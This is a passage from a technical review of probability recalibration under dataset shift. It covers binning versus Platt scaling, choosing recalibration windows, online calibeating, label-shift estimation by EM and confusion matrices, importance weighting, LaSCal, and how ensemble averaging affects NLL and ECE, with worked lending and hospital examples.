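which gives 0.75 here. The distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows how much the answer depends on a single case. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the recent ones, the value that matches its actual outcome is calibrated, although nobody knows beforehand which of the two that will be. This guarantee does not survive a change between the recent cases and the new one. With thousands of recent cases the two values almost coincide, but they can both be out of date.

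Histogram binning does not require the frequencies to rise from bin to bin, so it can correct groups of scores that now rank in the wrong order. But it gives every case in a bin the same probability. In *Field-aware Calibration*, Pan, Ao and colleagues (2020) found that histogram binning on loan data cut the average relative error within US states from 49% to 4%, while the AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.752.

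Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, work out how many bins to use. They measure a map's error by the average squared difference between the new probability and the true event frequency for each score. With $B$ equal-count bins and $n$ labelled cases, this error has two parts:

- **Noise:** each bin has $n/B$ cases, so the variance of its observed frequency is proportional to $B/n$.
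- **Merging:** each bin pools cases with different risks. The range of risks in a bin shrinks roughly as $1/B$, so the squared error from pooling them shrinks as $1/B^2$.

Using more bins increases the noise and reduces the merging error. The best number of bins grows as $n^{1/3}$, and the total error then falls as $n^{-2/3}$. For example, suppose the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the scores rank them correctly. With $B$ bins, the noise part is $B/(6n)$ and the merging part is $1/(12B^2)$, so their sum is smallest when $B = n^{1/3}$.

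| Labelled cases | Best number of bins | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 0.013 |

Halving the typical error of binning takes eight times as many labels. Platt scaling needs only four times as many if the true curve has the shape it assumes. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the typical error when that assumption was right was 0.011 for Platt scaling and 0.029 for binning (both 90th percentiles over 100 samples). When the assumption was wrong, the errors were 0.061 for Platt scaling and 0.028 for binning. With a few hundred recent outcomes, Platt scaling is usually the better choice even if the true curve differs slightly from the assumed shape.

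### Old maps and fresh ones

Developers usually fit the recalibration map on validation data from the training period. This map corrects errors the model already had then, such as overconfidence from too much training, but contains no information about later changes.

Suppose 20% of cases have the event in the last training year, and the rate then falls by two points a year while the mix of inputs stays the same. A frozen model keeps predicting 20% on average. A recalibration map fitted on the training period's validation data leaves that average unchanged, because it was correct at the time. In the fifth year the true rate is 10%, so the model is ten points too high with or without the old map. A map fitted on the fourth year's outcomes lowers the average to 12%, which is two points too high. The NLL added by the error in the average falls by a larger factor, from at least 0.037 for the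 frozen model to only 0.002 with yearly recalibration.

The delay causes the remaining two points of error. If outcomes take another year to arrive, as with twelve-month loan defaults, the latest complete labels are from the third year and the error is four points.

Boulanger compared an old calibrator with a refitted one on the intensive-care data. The three models were trained on admissions from 2008 to 2019 and tested on those from 2020 to 2022, when the event rate was 6.0%, up from 4.4%. The old calibrator kept the combining model and isotonic map from the earlier years, while the new one had both refitted on the later years.

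| Version, tested on 2020–2022 | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over from 2008–2019 | 0.019 | 0.0512 | 0.817 |
| Refitted on 2020–2022 | 0.000 | 0.0494 | 0.815 |

The ranking was as good as before, and the small difference in AUC is within the variation between training runs. The ECE of the carried-over version is nearly a third of the event rate and close to the 1.6-point rise in that rate, as expected if the version's average prediction had hardly changed.

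The refitted version's ECE of zero probably understates its calibration error. The refit used outcomes from the same three years as the test, although never those of the cases it was scoring. A hospital in early 2020 would not have had outcomes from those years, but it could have started refitting within weeks because the outcome is known within 12 hours. The ECE also used ten equal-width bins, and with an event rate of 6%, most predictions fall in the lowest bin, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

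Recalibrating with recent data doesn't always help. Pan and colleagues trained a network on six days of advertising clicks from the company Avazu, fitted recalibration maps on the next two days and tested them on the two days after that. They measured the average gap between predicted and actual click rates within each website. The gap was 0.0139 without recalibration, 0.0165 after Platt scaling and 0.0199 after isotonic regression. On a similar data set from Tencent, both methods reduced the gap slightly, from 0.0145 to about 0.014.

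The Avazu labels did contain useful information, since continuing to train the network on the same two days reduced the gap to 0.0120. A recalibration method that also used the inputs, such as the website, reduced it to 0.0121. A method that uses only the score has to correct a given score the same way on every website, which can make calibration worse on some of them.

Recalibration can also make calibration worse when a recent change reverses. If the event rate alternates between 10% and 12% each year, a frozen model that predicts 11% is off by one percentage point every year, while a model recalibrated on the previous year's outcomes is off by two.

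### How far back to go

Recent outcomes are relevant but few, and older ones are plentiful but stale. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for the average prediction. Suppose the event rate changes steadily by $\delta$ a year, $m$ labels arrive each year without delay, and the analyst uses the last $w$ years. The labels are $w/2$ years old on average, so the estimated rate is off by $\delta w/2$. Its sampling variance is $v/(mw)$, where $v$ is the event rate times one minus the event rate. The expected squared error is

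$$\left(\frac{\delta w}{2}\right)^2+\frac{v}{mw},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad w=\left(\frac{2v}{m\,\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a drift of two points a year and an event rate near 11%, so that $v$ is about 0.1:

| Labels per year | Best window | Labels in the window | Typical error in the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 months | 120 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 12 months | 500 | 1.7 points |
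| 4,000 | 6 months | 2,000 | 0.9 points |
| 32,000 | 3 months | 8,000 | 0.4 points |

A small clinic should therefore use labels from much further back than a large lender. If the drift is only one point a year, the best windows are about 1.6 times as long. Delays in receiving labels shorten the best window. With 500 labels a year, a one-year delay reduces it from 12 months to about 7, because each additional month adds to an error that is already large.

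The speed of drift is unknown, so analysts usually test several window lengths on past data. For each past date, they fit the recalibration map on the previous 3, 6, 12 or 24 months of outcomes available at that date, then compute the NLL on the following period. The window with the lowest average NLL is a reasonable choice, though a few years of history give only a rough answer. A sudden change, such as a new treatment guideline, is a reason to drop all earlier data.

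When cases are related, the number of labels can overstate how much information they contain. Boulanger's test data had 435,307 five-minute periods from only 5,049 patients. The sampling variance of the AUC was about 14 times what it would have been if the periods were independent, so they estimated the AUC about as precisely as roughly 31,000 independent periods would have. Similarly, a few weeks of intensive-care data may contain thousands of labels but too few patients for an isotonic fit.

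Different parts of the recalibration map can also be fitted to labels from different time windows. Sun and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the event rate fell from 50% to 10% through pure label shift, with 1,000 labels from before the change and 100 from after it. The model was miscalibrated from the start because its log-odds were only a quarter as large as they should have been.

| Labels used | Average squared error |
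|---|---|
| Old labels only, binned | 0.019 |
| New labels only, binned | 0.051 |
| Old and new class frequencies only, without binning | 0.026 |
| Map from the old labels, then a correction for the new class frequencies | 0.0034 |

Using the new labels alone did worst because 100 cases allow only four or five bins. The resulting probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but the bins grouped cases with very different risks. The combined method used the 1,000 old labels to estimate the shape of the curve and the 100 new ones only to estimate the event rate, which requires far fewer cases. In theory, once old labels are plentiful, halving the combined method's squared error requires about twice as many new labels, compared with 2.8 times as many for binning from scratch.

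The simulation gives the combined method an advantage because the simulated shift is exactly the kind the method assumes. On real data, fitting an intercept to the recent cases is safer than correcting by the ratio of the event rates. For the coronary model in Innsbruck, the ratio would have made the overestimation worse, while a fitted intercept would have reduced it. An organisation could therefore fit the slope or the isotonic map on several years of outcomes and refit only the intercept every few months.

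Recalibrating on a few relevant labels can work better than reusing a calibration map fitted on older data. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and moved them between kinds of task, such as from mathematics to summarizing. Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the predictions worse in about a third of the transfers (a harm rate of 0.34). Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09. Changes between tasks are probably larger than most changes between years, so an old map may do less harm in a yearly test.

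### Updating after every outcome

Online recalibration updates the calibration map each time an outcome arrives, instead of once a year. Some online methods have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses to make the forecasts perform poorly.

A forecaster who announces a single definite probability cannot guarantee calibration against an opponent who knows the forecast and controls the outcome. The opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that the forecaster can avoid this by drawing each forecast at random from several values, with the opponent knowing the chance of each value but not which one is drawn. Over a long enough sequence, the calibration error can then be made as small as desired. Foster later showed that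 each draw needs only two neighbouring values, such as 0.25 and 0.35. Roughly, one has been too low in the past and the other too high, so either outcome tends to improve the record of one of them.

This guarantee requires no model or inputs, so a method can satisfy it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's method on historical rain data, in the long run it predicted the average frequency of rain on wet and dry days alike. The guarantee also covers the sequence as a whole, not each year. If an event happens 20% of the time for five years and 10% for the next five, a constant forecast of 15% is perfectly calibrated over the decade but off by five percentage points in every year.

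Gupta and Ramdas keep the information from the inputs by starting with a trained model. Their method has two stages:

1. *Online Platt scaling* adjusts the slope and intercept slightly after every outcome, in the direction that would have lowered the NLL.
2. *Calibeating* sorts the resulting forecasts into ten bins and corrects each bin from its own history. If the event has followed 85% of the forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, the next forecast in that bin becomes 0.85. A second version runs Foster's randomized method separately in each bin.

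For the first stage, they prove a limit on the total NLL over $T$ cases. It exceeds that of the best fixed slope $a$ and intercept $b$, chosen with hindsight, by at most

$$2\left(e^{R}+10R\right)\ln T+1,$$

provided that $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is at most $R$ (which must be at least 1) and the model's scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99. For $R=2$, this is 0.05 per case after 10,000 cases and 0.0008 after a million.

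This guarantee is weak when the data drift, because it only compares a method with the best fixed map. In the example of the falling event rate, the best fixed map for the five later years predicts about 14% on average, which is four percentage points too low in the first year and four too high in the last. A method could make errors of that size and still satisfy the guarantee. As a next step, Gupta and Ramdas suggest algorithms that control the loss on the most recent cases.

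With ten bins, the randomized version of calibeating guarantees an expected calibration error of at most $0.05+20/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ cases. This bound is 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million, so it is too loose to be of much use for most yearly tests.

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantees. Gupta and Ramdas created drift in four public data sets by sorting the cases. For example, they ordered 12,000 bank customers roughly by age, trained a random forest on the first 1,000 and then predicted which of the others would open a term deposit. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than both the unmodified model and a fixed Platt map. Adding the simpler form of calibeating gave the lowest calibration error on all four data sets, with almost no loss of refinement.

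On these data sets, ordinary Platt scaling refitted at intervals (every 500 cases for the bank customers) did almost as well as the online version. In simulations with stronger drift, such as an event rate that rose from 50% to 90%, it did much worse than the online version. Each refit gave equal weight to every outcome since the start, so the old cases slowed its response to the drift. Refitting on a shorter window might have removed much of the difference, but the experiments did not include this.

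Sorting customers by age changes the mix of inputs, but it doesn't reproduce what happens to a bank over ten years. The online methods also use each outcome before making the next forecast. This is nearly possible for advertising clicks and for deterioration within 12 hours. When loans take a year to default, a lender makes thousands of forecasts before learning the first outcome, so updating after every outcome has little advantage over refitting the recalibration map every month.

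## Correcting probabilities before new labels arrive

A lender may have data on this year's borrowers a year before it learns which of them defaulted. Several methods use such unlabelled cases to correct a frozen model's probabilities. Each relies on an assumption about what has changed, because whether the probability of the outcome for a given input has changed cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

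Model C from the earlier comparison correctly gave 800 of 1,000 cases a probability of 0.05 and the other 200 a probability of 0.80. Suppose the cases are borrowers, and the next 1,000 borrowers have exactly the same mix of inputs. If nothing has changed in the new year, 200 of them will default. If a recession has doubled everyone's odds of default, the true probabilities are 0.095 and 0.89, and 254 will default. A method that uses only inputs must predict the same number of defaults in both scenarios, so its prediction will be off by at least 27 in one of them. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the problem is underspecified without assumptions that relate the old data to the new.

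A change in the inputs also does not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose 875 of the new borrowers score 0.05 and 125 score 0.80. Under covariate shift, model C's probabilities are still correct, and about 144 of these borrowers will default. Under label shift, the correct probabilities for the two groups are 0.023 and 0.64, and about 100 will default.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

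Under label shift, the odds correction needs only the new class frequencies. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm that estimates them from unlabelled cases. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the model's probability of class $k$ for new case $i$, $p_k$ that class's old frequency and $q_k$ the current estimate of its new frequency.

1. Start with $q_k=p_k$.
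2. Correct every new case's probabilities with the current estimate:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{(q_k/p_k)\,f_k(x_i)}{\sum_j (q_j/p_j)\,f_j(x_i)}.$$

3. Replace each $q_k$ with the average of $r_{ik}$ over all new cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing. The last $r_{ik}$ are the corrected probabilities.

For the 875 and 125 borrowers, with an old default rate of 20%, the algorithm gives:

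| Iteration | Default rate used | 0.05 becomes | 0.80 becomes | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.050 | 0.800 | 14.4% |
| Second | 14.4% | 0.034 | 0.729 | 12.1% |
| Limit | 10% | 0.023 | 0.640 | 10% |

The algorithm finds the class frequencies that make the new inputs most likely. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one.

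Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed another estimate in 2018, which uses a confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true classes. Suppose the model flags everyone with a score above 0.5. On old labelled cases, it flags a share $t$ of defaulters and a share $f$ of the others. If it flags a share $u$ of the new cases and their default rate is $q$, then

$$u=q\,t+(1-q)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{u-f}{t-f}.$$

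Model C flags 80% of defaulters and 5% of non-defaulters. It flags 12.5% of the new borrowers, which again gives a default rate of 10%. With more classes, the method inverts the confusion matrix to get the ratio of new to old frequency for each class. Lipton and colleagues use these ratios as weights to retrain the model, but the odds correction can use them too.

Both methods need a classifier that separates the classes well. With 1,000 new borrowers, the flagged share has a standard error of about one percentage point. Dividing by $t-f=0.75$ gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the default rate. If a weak model flags 50% of defaulters and 40% of the others, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and dividing by $t-f=0.1$ raises it to about 16 points for the default rate. EM is also imprecise when the two classes have similar scores, because very different default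 rates then fit the new scores almost equally well.

The scores can sometimes show that label shift does not hold. If it does hold, model C should flag between 5% and 80% of borrowers, whatever the default rate. If the model flagged 3%, the formula would give a default rate of −2.7%, due to either noise or a false assumption. Lipton's method sets negative ratios to zero, which can hide this warning. Recent estimators, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still assume label shift.

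### Why EM needs a calibrated model

The confusion-matrix estimate does not depend on the scale of the scores, because it uses values of $t$ and $f$ measured on labelled cases. EM treats the predicted probabilities as correct. Model B gives the same two groups probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. Its average prediction for the 875 and 125 borrowers is 20%, which equals the old default rate, so EM stops immediately at 20%, although the true rate has halved to 10%. If the mix had stayed at 800 and 200, EM would have settled on 34%, although the true rate would still have been 20%. The confusion-matrix estimate is right in both cases, because B flags the same people as C.

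Alexandari and colleagues prove that, without any shift, EM returns the old frequencies only if $p_k$ equals the model's average prediction on the old data. They therefore set $p_k$ to that average, which is 26% for B, instead of the observed frequency. EM then estimates no shift when there is none, and lowers its estimate of the rate from 26% to 15% when the true rate halves. This is much better, but B still overestimates everyone's risk, so it needs recalibration on old labels first.

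The choice between observed frequencies and average predictions can greatly change how EM affects accuracy. In one test, on photographs of the retina, the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. After temperature scaling, EM lowered accuracy by about 92 percentage points when it used the observed frequencies and raised it by about 2 when it used the average predictions. When calibration included class biases as well as the temperature, both versions raised accuracy by almost 4 points.

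Alexandari and colleagues compared the estimators on handwritten digits, two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and the retinal images. They changed the class frequencies by resampling the test images, either with random proportions or with one class set to a chosen share, and typically ran 100 trials per setting. Under a strong shift on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 cases, calibration with class biases cut EM's median squared error in the frequency ratios from 0.0080 to 0.0002, while temperature scaling alone cut it only to 0.0069. The confusion-matrix estimate's error stayed near 0.001 with or without calibration, so it was more accurate than uncalibrated EM but less accurate than EM calibrated with class biases. On CIFAR-100, a regularized version of the confusion-matrix method remained slightly better than EM under mild shifts with 10,000 cases.

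They also tested how to choose the calibration method. In each trial, they selected the method with the lowest NLL or ECE on unshifted test data, then applied EM. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over the uncorrected model, in percentage points.

| Test | Chosen by NLL | Chosen by ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild shift, 4,000 cases | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, strong shift, 4,000 cases | 5.78 | 5.85 |
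| CIFAR-10, one class at 90%, 8,000 cases | 17.36 | 16.45 |
| Retinal images, 90% healthy, 1,500 cases | 3.73 | 2.47 |

Choosing by NLL usually worked better than choosing by ECE, though not in every row. The difference was larger for the frequencies. In the third test, choosing by ECE made their squared error about 59 times as large. The choice mattered much less for the confusion-matrix methods. A likely reason is that the ECE used covered only the top class, whereas EM adds up the probabilities of all classes. On CIFAR-100, the method with the lowest ECE had no class bias terms, while the one with the lowest NLL did.

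These experiments were built so that the label shift assumption held, and they measured accuracy and frequency ratios, not calibration after the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* measured calibration in a simulation where the event rate rose from 50% to 80%. Correcting with estimated frequencies gave nearly perfect calibration, almost the same as correcting with the true ones. A separate model from the one that makes the predictions can also estimate the frequencies. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) use a calibrated second classifier only to estimate them, on a continuing stream of unlabelled cases.

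### Reweighting old cases under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, old labels are still valid for the inputs they belong to, but the old cases have the wrong mix. Importance weighting corrects the mix. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on a case, such as its NLL after recalibration. Because $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both periods,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)]=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

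An analyst can therefore fit Platt scaling or a temperature on old labelled cases and multiply each case's loss by $w(x)$. In the earlier mixed-group example, two groups with true rates of 0.1 and 0.5 went from equal shares to 80% and 20%. The weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the weighted event rate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, which equals the true rate in the new mix.

With many inputs, nobody knows the two densities. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of both, a case that this classifier gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

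A few large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 990 of 1,000 old cases have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50.5. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only 39. The ten cases represent half of the new population. If their true risk is 20%, there is an 11% chance that none of them had the event, which would make the estimated risk for that half zero, and a 12% chance that at least four did, which would make it 40% or more. If some new inputs have no old counterpart, such as a new loan product, the weight is infinite and reweighting the old labels cannot represent those inputs.

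Pampari and Ermon first tested weighted recalibration with known weights, on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes whose ratio they changed. When the ratio went from 1:4 to 4:1, ordinary Platt scaling on old labels raised the ECE from 0.134 to 0.163, while the weighted version lowered it to 0.040, close to the 0.037 achieved with new labels. Changing the class ratio is label shift, although they describe it as covariate shift, so the test mainly shows that weighting works when the weights are right. When they added enough noise to the weights, the recalibrated model became worse than the original.

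Estimated weights were less reliable. Pampari and Ermon moved a network between four styles of picture, such as clip art and product photographs, in all 12 directions. Weighted Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the unweighted version in 11 cases and the same ECE in one, but it had a lower ECE than no recalibration in only eight. For temperature scaling, weighting helped in six cases and hurt in six. A change of style is probably larger than most changes between years, which would make the weights harder to estimate.

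### Estimating calibration error without labels

Unlabelled cases can also be used to estimate the calibration error. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) does this under label shift. To estimate the event rate among new cases in each bin of scores, the method takes the share of old cases that fell in the bin and had the event, multiplies it by the ratio of new to old overall event rates, and divides by the share of new cases in the bin.

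For model C, 16% of the old cases scored 0.80 and defaulted. Halving the default rate reduces this share to 8%. Since 12.5% of the new borrowers score 0.80, the estimated default rate among them is 0.08/0.125 = 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.023 for the other new borrowers. Comparing these estimated rates with the scores gives an ECE of 0.044, which is the correct value under label shift.

In tests on images of lymph nodes, Popordanoska and colleagues changed the ratio of healthy to cancerous samples from 5:1 to 1:4. Their estimate of calibration error, made without labels, stayed close to the error measured with labels, though its variance grew with the shift. The estimate was too high with 1,000 cases and needed about 4,000 to be accurate. It also depends on good estimates of the class frequencies. In an earlier version of the work, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without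 labels* (2023), the calibration estimate improved when the researchers supplied the true ratios.

The recalibration method LaSCal chooses the temperature with the lowest estimated calibration error. The table gives the calibration error, averaged over four models, on new data with equal class frequencies. The errors use squared gaps, summed over the classes and multiplied by 100.

| Data | No recalibration | Temperature from old labels | Class-bias method of Alexandari and colleagues | LaSCal |
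|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal's large improvement on CIFAR-100 should be interpreted cautiously. Popordanoska and colleagues found that its temperatures there were considerably higher than other methods' and suspect that the optimization is the cause. A very high temperature moves all 100 probabilities towards 1%, which was each class's actual frequency in the test set, so it can lower the calibration error while discarding information. This loss would show up in the NLL. LaSCal's error estimate can also be used with other calibration maps, such as a temperature with class biases.

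### Matching cases that share a score

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) starts from the condition that, under covariate shift, the event frequency at a score stays the same if and only if the average true probability among cases with that score does. In the mixed-group example, this average falls from 0.30 to 0.18, so calibration is lost. If the two groups had kept equal shares at that score, a change in how many people received it would not have affected calibration there. The old and new inputs therefore do not have to match overall.

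Their method turns the condition into a penalty during training. In each bin of scores, it compares the average estimated probability of the outcome for old and new cases, and it weights the differences by the bins' shares of new cases:

$$L=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b^{\text{new}}}{n^{\text{new}}}\left\|\overline{P}_b^{\text{old}}-\overline{P}_b^{\text{new}}\right\|.$$

This method avoids large importance weights but needs an estimate of $P(Y\mid X)$ from an extra output layer trained on old labels. That estimate is likely to be least accurate for unfamiliar inputs, where the correction matters most. If it were accurate for the new inputs, it could replace the model's predictions.

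Dong and colleagues trained networks on two collections of digit images and tested them on a third. The table gives the ECE for LeNet-5, a small network. TransCal is an importance-weighting method. The last column gives results obtained with labels from the third collection.

| New collection | No recalibration | TransCal | Expectation Consistency Loss | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 27.3% | 26.9% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
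| USPS, handwritten digits | 22.9% | 21.8% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 61.9% | 63.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

The new loss reduced the error by about two thirds, and across three kinds of network it changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points. But an ECE of 21.5% is still too high for most decisions, and using labels gives far better results. These collections differ from each other much more than consecutive years of the same data usually do.

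### When the assumption is false

A correction method that is exact when its assumption holds can make a good model worse when a different assumption holds instead. The table again uses the 875 borrowers with a score of 0.05 and the 125 with a score of 0.80. Weighted recalibration leaves model C unchanged because C's probabilities were correct for both groups on the old data.

| What happened | Actual defaults | Expected after EM or the confusion-matrix correction | Expected after weighted recalibration |
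|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 100 | 100 | 144 |
| Covariate shift | 144 | 100 | 144 |
| Covariate shift, and everyone's odds doubled | 194 | 100 | 144 |

Under covariate shift, the label-shift correction raises a perfectly calibrated model's ECE from zero to 0.044. The estimate behind LaSCal would also be wrong, putting the uncorrected model's ECE at 0.044 instead of zero. In the recession example, where the inputs do not change, it would put the ECE at zero instead of 0.054. The Expectation Consistency Loss would make no correction there either, because it assumes covariate shift.

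Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal under mixed shifts, using reviews by new users and wildlife photographs from new locations. They changed the class frequencies in both datasets. LaSCal did better than temperature scaling fitted on old labels for every model. These results support using such a correction when most of the change is in the class frequencies, but they are little evidence about concept shift.

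An organisation can test the corrections on an earlier year by hiding that year's outcomes, applying each correction and comparing the NLLs. If the label-shift correction would have worked in most past years, label shift is a reasonable assumption for the current one, although a recession or a new treatment can break the pattern.

### Input drift as a warning

Many organisations monitor input changes because they can do so immediately. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues tested whether such changes coincide with changes in performance. They used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, from the public MIMIC-IV database. For each year, they trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model (another combination of decision trees) to predict death in hospital, then tested every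 model on all 12 years.

The input data fell into two groups of years, before and after the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Models generally did better on years in the same group as their training data. The researchers also grouped the years by model performance, and this grouping was significantly associated with the grouping by input data in 23 of 24 tests.

All 24 tests cover the same 12 years and essentially the same break, so they are far from independent evidence. The database also disguises admission dates, so the assigned year can be off by up to one year in either direction. Most importantly, the study measured the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, precision, recall, accuracy and the F1 score, but not calibration. Its results therefore support using input drift as a warning of worse ranking or classification after a change in coding, but they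 don't show whether input drift also warns of worse calibration.

In the borrower examples, a change in the mix from 200 to 125 high scores would set off an alarm even if model C were still perfectly calibrated, while a recession that doubled everyone's odds might set off none. An alarm is therefore a better reason to obtain some outcomes early, where possible, than to change the probabilities. Outcomes for high-scoring borrowers are more useful than a random sample for distinguishing label shift from covariate shift. Among 100 borrowers with a score of 0.80, label shift implies about 64 defaults and covariate shift about 80, a difference of more than three standard deviations. A random sample of 100 borrowers would contain about 10 defaults under label shift and 14 under covariate shift, too small a difference to tell the two apart.

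## Ensembles and other averages over models

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models, which makes the prediction less confident wherever the models disagree. Averaging needs no labels from the later years, so it could help before outcomes arrive, whereas recalibrating a finished model works best with recent labels. The ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members, but averaging can raise or lower ECE, depending on how confident the members were.

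### Three ways to obtain many predictions

A *deep ensemble* is the simplest method:

1. Train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Run every new case through all of them.
3. Average their probabilities.

The networks in an ensemble end up with different weights that fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions are mostly similar on familiar inputs and tend to differ more on unfamiliar ones, so averaging them lowers confidence more on the unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling can't do this because it divides the logits for every input by the same number.

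*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same case through the network many times with different units switched off, and averages the results.

A *variational Bayesian network* gives each weight a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, instead of a single value. Training looks for the distribution $q$ of the weights $W$ that minimizes

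$$\text{KL}\left[q(W)\,\|\,P(W)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln P(D\mid W)\right],$$

where $D$ is the training data and $P(W)$ is a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The KL term (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) penalizes weights that stray from the prior, and the other term is the expected total NLL on the training labels. For each prediction, the software draws weights as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, runs the case through the network, repeats this many times and averages. Writing the draw in this form lets ordinary gradient methods adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

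All three methods approximate an average over every possible set of weights, with each set counted in proportion to its probability given the training data.

### What averaging guarantees

Suppose $M$ members give the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ to the outcome that occurred. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality then gives

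$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\ln p_m\right).$$

The left side is the ensemble's NLL on the case, and the right side is the members' average NLL. The inequality holds for each case, so it also holds for the whole test set, in any year and under any kind of shift. The two sides are equal only if all members give the outcome the same probability. For example, if two members give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their average NLL is 0.916, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693.

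The comparison is with the members' average NLL, so the best member can still beat the ensemble. Suppose an event happens half the time. One member uses a signal that is right 80% of the time to predict 0.8 or 0.2, and another always predicts 0.5. Their NLLs are 0.500 and 0.693. Averaging their predictions gives 0.65 or 0.35, with an NLL of 0.555, which is lower than the mean of the two NLLs but higher than the first member's.

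ECE has no such guarantee. Both members in this example are perfectly calibrated, yet their average has an ECE of 0.15, because the event happens 80% of the time when the ensemble predicts 0.65. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight.

### Two members in two years

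Now suppose both members are informative. The event again happens half the time, and each member receives its own signal, which is right 80% of the time. The signals' errors are independent. Each member predicts 0.8 after a positive signal and 0.2 after a negative one, so it has an ECE of 0 and an NLL of 0.500.

The signals agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time, but the average still predicts 0.8 for the outcome they indicate, a gap of 0.141. When they disagree, the average predicts 0.5, which is correct. The ECE is therefore 0.68 × 0.141, or 0.096. The NLL improves to 0.429.

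In a later year, the signals are right only 65% of the time, but each member still predicts 0.8 or 0.2, so its ECE is 0.15. The signals agree in 54.5% of cases and are right in 78% of those, close to the average prediction of 0.8.

| Prediction | Training year: ECE | Training year: NLL | Later year: ECE | Later year: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.708 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.014 | 0.607 |
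| Average, recalibrated in the training year | 0 | 0.374 | 0.090 | 0.688 |

The last row uses a temperature of 0.5, which raises the averaged prediction of 0.8 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The resulting predictions are perfectly calibrated in the training year, but the average's lower confidence would have helped in the later year.

The ensemble improves NLL only when its members disagree. In each of those cases, NLL falls from 0.916 to 0.693, a gain of 0.223. Their share rises from 32% to 45.5%, so the average gain over all cases rises from 0.071 to 0.102.

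Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a general formula for the loss of confidence. For a binary prediction $p$ of an outcome $Y$ that is 0 or 1, they define

$$\text{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\right].$$

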